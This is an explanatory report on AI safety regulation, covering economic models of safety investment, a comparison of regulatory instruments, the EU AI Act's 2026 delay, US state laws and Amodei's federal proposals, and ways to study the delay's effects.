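In this example, any standard for the deployer between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, such a range exists no matter how the companies split the revenue, unless one of them gets all of it. A standard at or above the level the companies would reach on their own never lowers safety.

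A safety standard that applies to both companies can give them a safer product and more profit. Without one, both do too little safety work, because each pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half of the extra revenue. The standard works like an enforceable promise between them to do more.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy's model of travel agencies, a standard below the market level changes nothing and a stricter one never lowers investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model to how that model treats costs, competition and bargaining. The cost formula determines how a deployer reacts when its supplier does less. Tsoy's agencies have a target level of safety and make up any shortfall even without a rule. The deployer in the earlier model adds 0.25 however little the developer has done, so only a rule makes it fill the gap. Tsoy's provider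 also negotiates its fee after investing, so it can charge less if it has done less, whereas the developer in the earlier model agrees on its share before investing.

The bank that rents a model for its refund agent is probably closer to Tsoy's case, because it can see how safe the model is before agreeing to pay. A hospital that signs a revenue-sharing deal before a developer builds its system is closer to the other case. A regulator can avoid the problem in both cases by setting standards for developers as well as deployers, and by finding out what firms already do before deciding how strict to make them.

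### Which rules suit which practices

Different rules can achieve the same level of safety at very different costs to a firm. One of Tsoy's travel agencies, with 10,000 sales, chose 10 units of effective safety data. The table uses Tsoy's formulas to compare three ways of raising this to 14.1, with the provider's data unchanged. The agency's cost includes accidents, fines and its own safety data.

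| | Agency's cost | Government's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 16.0 | 0 |
| Minimum standard of 14.1 | 17.2 | 0 |
| Fines that double the cost of each accident | 24.3 | +7.1 |
| Subsidy for half the cost of safety data | 12.1 | −5.1 |

Fines are the most likely of the three to discourage the agency from using AI. Tsoy also finds that a subsidy should go to whoever does the extra safety work. If the agencies rely entirely on the provider's data, paying them to collect their own may achieve nothing.

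For other safety practices, the choice depends largely on what an outsider can check.

| Instrument | Practices it suits | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards | Access limits, logs and other controls that an inspector can check | The standard is below what firms already do |
| Audits | Evaluation, and tests of whether controls work | Firms choose lenient auditors |
| Liability | Preventing everyday errors that victims can trace | The damage is more than the firm can pay |
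| Incident reporting | Monitoring | Firms that monitor less have less to report |
| Procurement rules | Controls on AI that governments buy | Many firms don't sell to governments |
| Insurance | Preventing frequent accidents | Insurers have too few past claims to price a rare disaster |

Incident reporting also needs a clear definition of an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. It suggests that uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason.

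### Rules that require documents and rules that require controls

A firm can satisfy some rules by writing a document, while others require a safeguard that works. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains both kinds. A rule of the second kind bans AI systems that can foreseeably be made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse, must demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely, so a written policy against it wouldn't be enough.

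The same regulation relaxed a duty on staff training. The AI Act had required firms to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but firms now only have to take measures to support that understanding. A firm could probably comply by offering a course, even if its staff learned little from it.

In the company disclosures, far more companies report an AI strategy than a policy on human oversight. A law that requires policies would probably produce more policies, but might do little to improve the controls themselves. Still, documents have some value, since outsiders could follow how Anthropic changed its safety commitments only because the company published each version. A penalty for false statements would also make it riskier to publish a policy that nobody follows.

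Rules that require working controls are harder to enforce, because somebody has to test the controls. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework under which CAISI, a US government AI testing centre, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If CAISI could test only three of the six models developers released in a quarter, the other three could legally reach the public without a completed evaluation.

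### The law in December 2026

The EU postponed the main part of its AI Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline for many high-risk AI systems. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the new dates.

| Duties | Old date | New date |
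|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk AI, for example in hiring, education and biometrics | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI covered by product-safety laws | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| New bans on sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The European Union says the delay happened mainly because technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that were supposed to check compliance. This made complying more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

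The main US laws on frontier developers are state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both mainly require documents and reports rather than particular safeguards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each developer.

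Congress has not passed a comparable law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but that no new laws had passed by December 2. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes one bill that could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that a new law would also have to survive a possible veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. The government can already act under other laws, as it did when it used export controls to suspend Fable 5.

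### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for a federal law. As VandeHei and Allen summarise them, developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to independent audits and host outside evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could block training or releases.

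Several of these proposals address problems from earlier sections. Independent audits would help if developers have a reason to avoid finding that their own models are dangerous. The wait would give every developer time for testing, and the power to block a release would protect outsiders when a developer gains from going ahead. Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply, which fits the race models, where a company that slows down alone loses ground. Anthropic also said it had delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, so it is willing to slow down somewhat without a law.

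David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues the rules impose fixed costs that large developers can afford and startups can't. A $2 million audit is 0.02% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion a year, and 20% for one with $10 million. Fixed costs can drive small companies out of the market without giving any company a reason to add safety beyond what the rule requires.

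Sacks is especially worried about the many small custom models that businesses use. A law could exempt them by covering only the most capable models, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. The EU has tried to solve the cost problem by easing some duties for small firms, and its July regulation extends this help to somewhat larger ones.

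Large developers may have other reasons to ask for regulation. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, both companies would choose to have standards because each earns more when the other has to do its share. Developers in a race might likewise want a rule that slows everyone down. But a rule can reduce a danger that all developers share and still shut out new rivals, so a sincere motive doesn't guarantee that a proposal is good. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

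Capture could also happen through the auditors, if developers can choose and pay the most lenient ones. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and would create a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies.

### How the EU's delay could serve as a test

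There seems to be no direct evidence on whether AI rules raise or lower AI use. Tsoy warns that strict rules might slow adoption, but only on theoretical grounds. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, German firms used AI less than American ones, but so did British and Australian firms, which are outside the EU. The EU found that compliance was a heavy burden, but this doesn't show how many firms used less AI because of it.

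The EU's delay could provide some evidence. Researchers could compare firms whose duties the EU postponed, such as those that sell or use hiring software, with firms whose duties it did not change, such as those with ordinary customer-service chatbots. Suppose they found the following changes (the numbers are invented).

| | Duties postponed | Duties not postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Log what their AI does, before and after | 40%, 46% | 40%, 55% |
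| Use AI agents widely, before and after | 20%, 32% | 20%, 28% |

Logging rose by 6 percentage points in the group with the delay and 15 in the other, so the delay would seem to have reduced logging by 9 points. Wide use of agents rose by 12 points in the group with the delay and 8 in the other, so the delay would seem to have increased wide use by 4 points.

If firms with postponed duties logged less and used more AI than the others, that would be weak evidence that logging and AI are substitutes. The delay also spared these firms the paperwork that comes with high-risk AI, which could increase AI use even if the two were complements. It would be more informative if these firms used less AI than the others despite being spared the paperwork, because that would be hard to explain unless the controls had made AI more valuable.

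Firms also had plenty of warning about the delay. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Commission made its proposal in 2025, and Parliament adopted amendments on March 26, 2026 and its final position on June 16. Some firms probably stopped preparing months before the delay became law, while others had already paid for their controls and kept them. Researchers would therefore need data from before the proposal.

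Other parts of the regulation could distort the comparison. It relaxed the training duty for firms in both groups. It also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so some AI systems may no longer count as high-risk, which would leave their owners with no deadline to prepare for. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period in which high-risk systems put on the market before the duties apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Firms therefore have a reason to launch early and put off major upgrades. A rush of launches in late 2027 might then be mistaken for an effect of lighter regulation on AI use in general.

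The two groups of firms also differ in ways unrelated to the delay. Employers may be more careful with hiring software than with a chatbot because they fear discrimination lawsuits. Many large companies use one governance team for both kinds of AI, so a delay for one system could change how they treat the others. Researchers would at least have to check that both groups were changing at the same pace before 2025.

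A second comparison will become possible on December 2, 2027, when the duties start to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems. They will not apply to high-risk systems covered by product-safety laws until eight months later. Because both groups are high-risk, they may be more alike than hiring software and chatbots, although a tool that screens job applicants has little in common with the safety system of a lift. Researchers could start recording the controls and AI use of firms in both groups now, before the duties apply to either.
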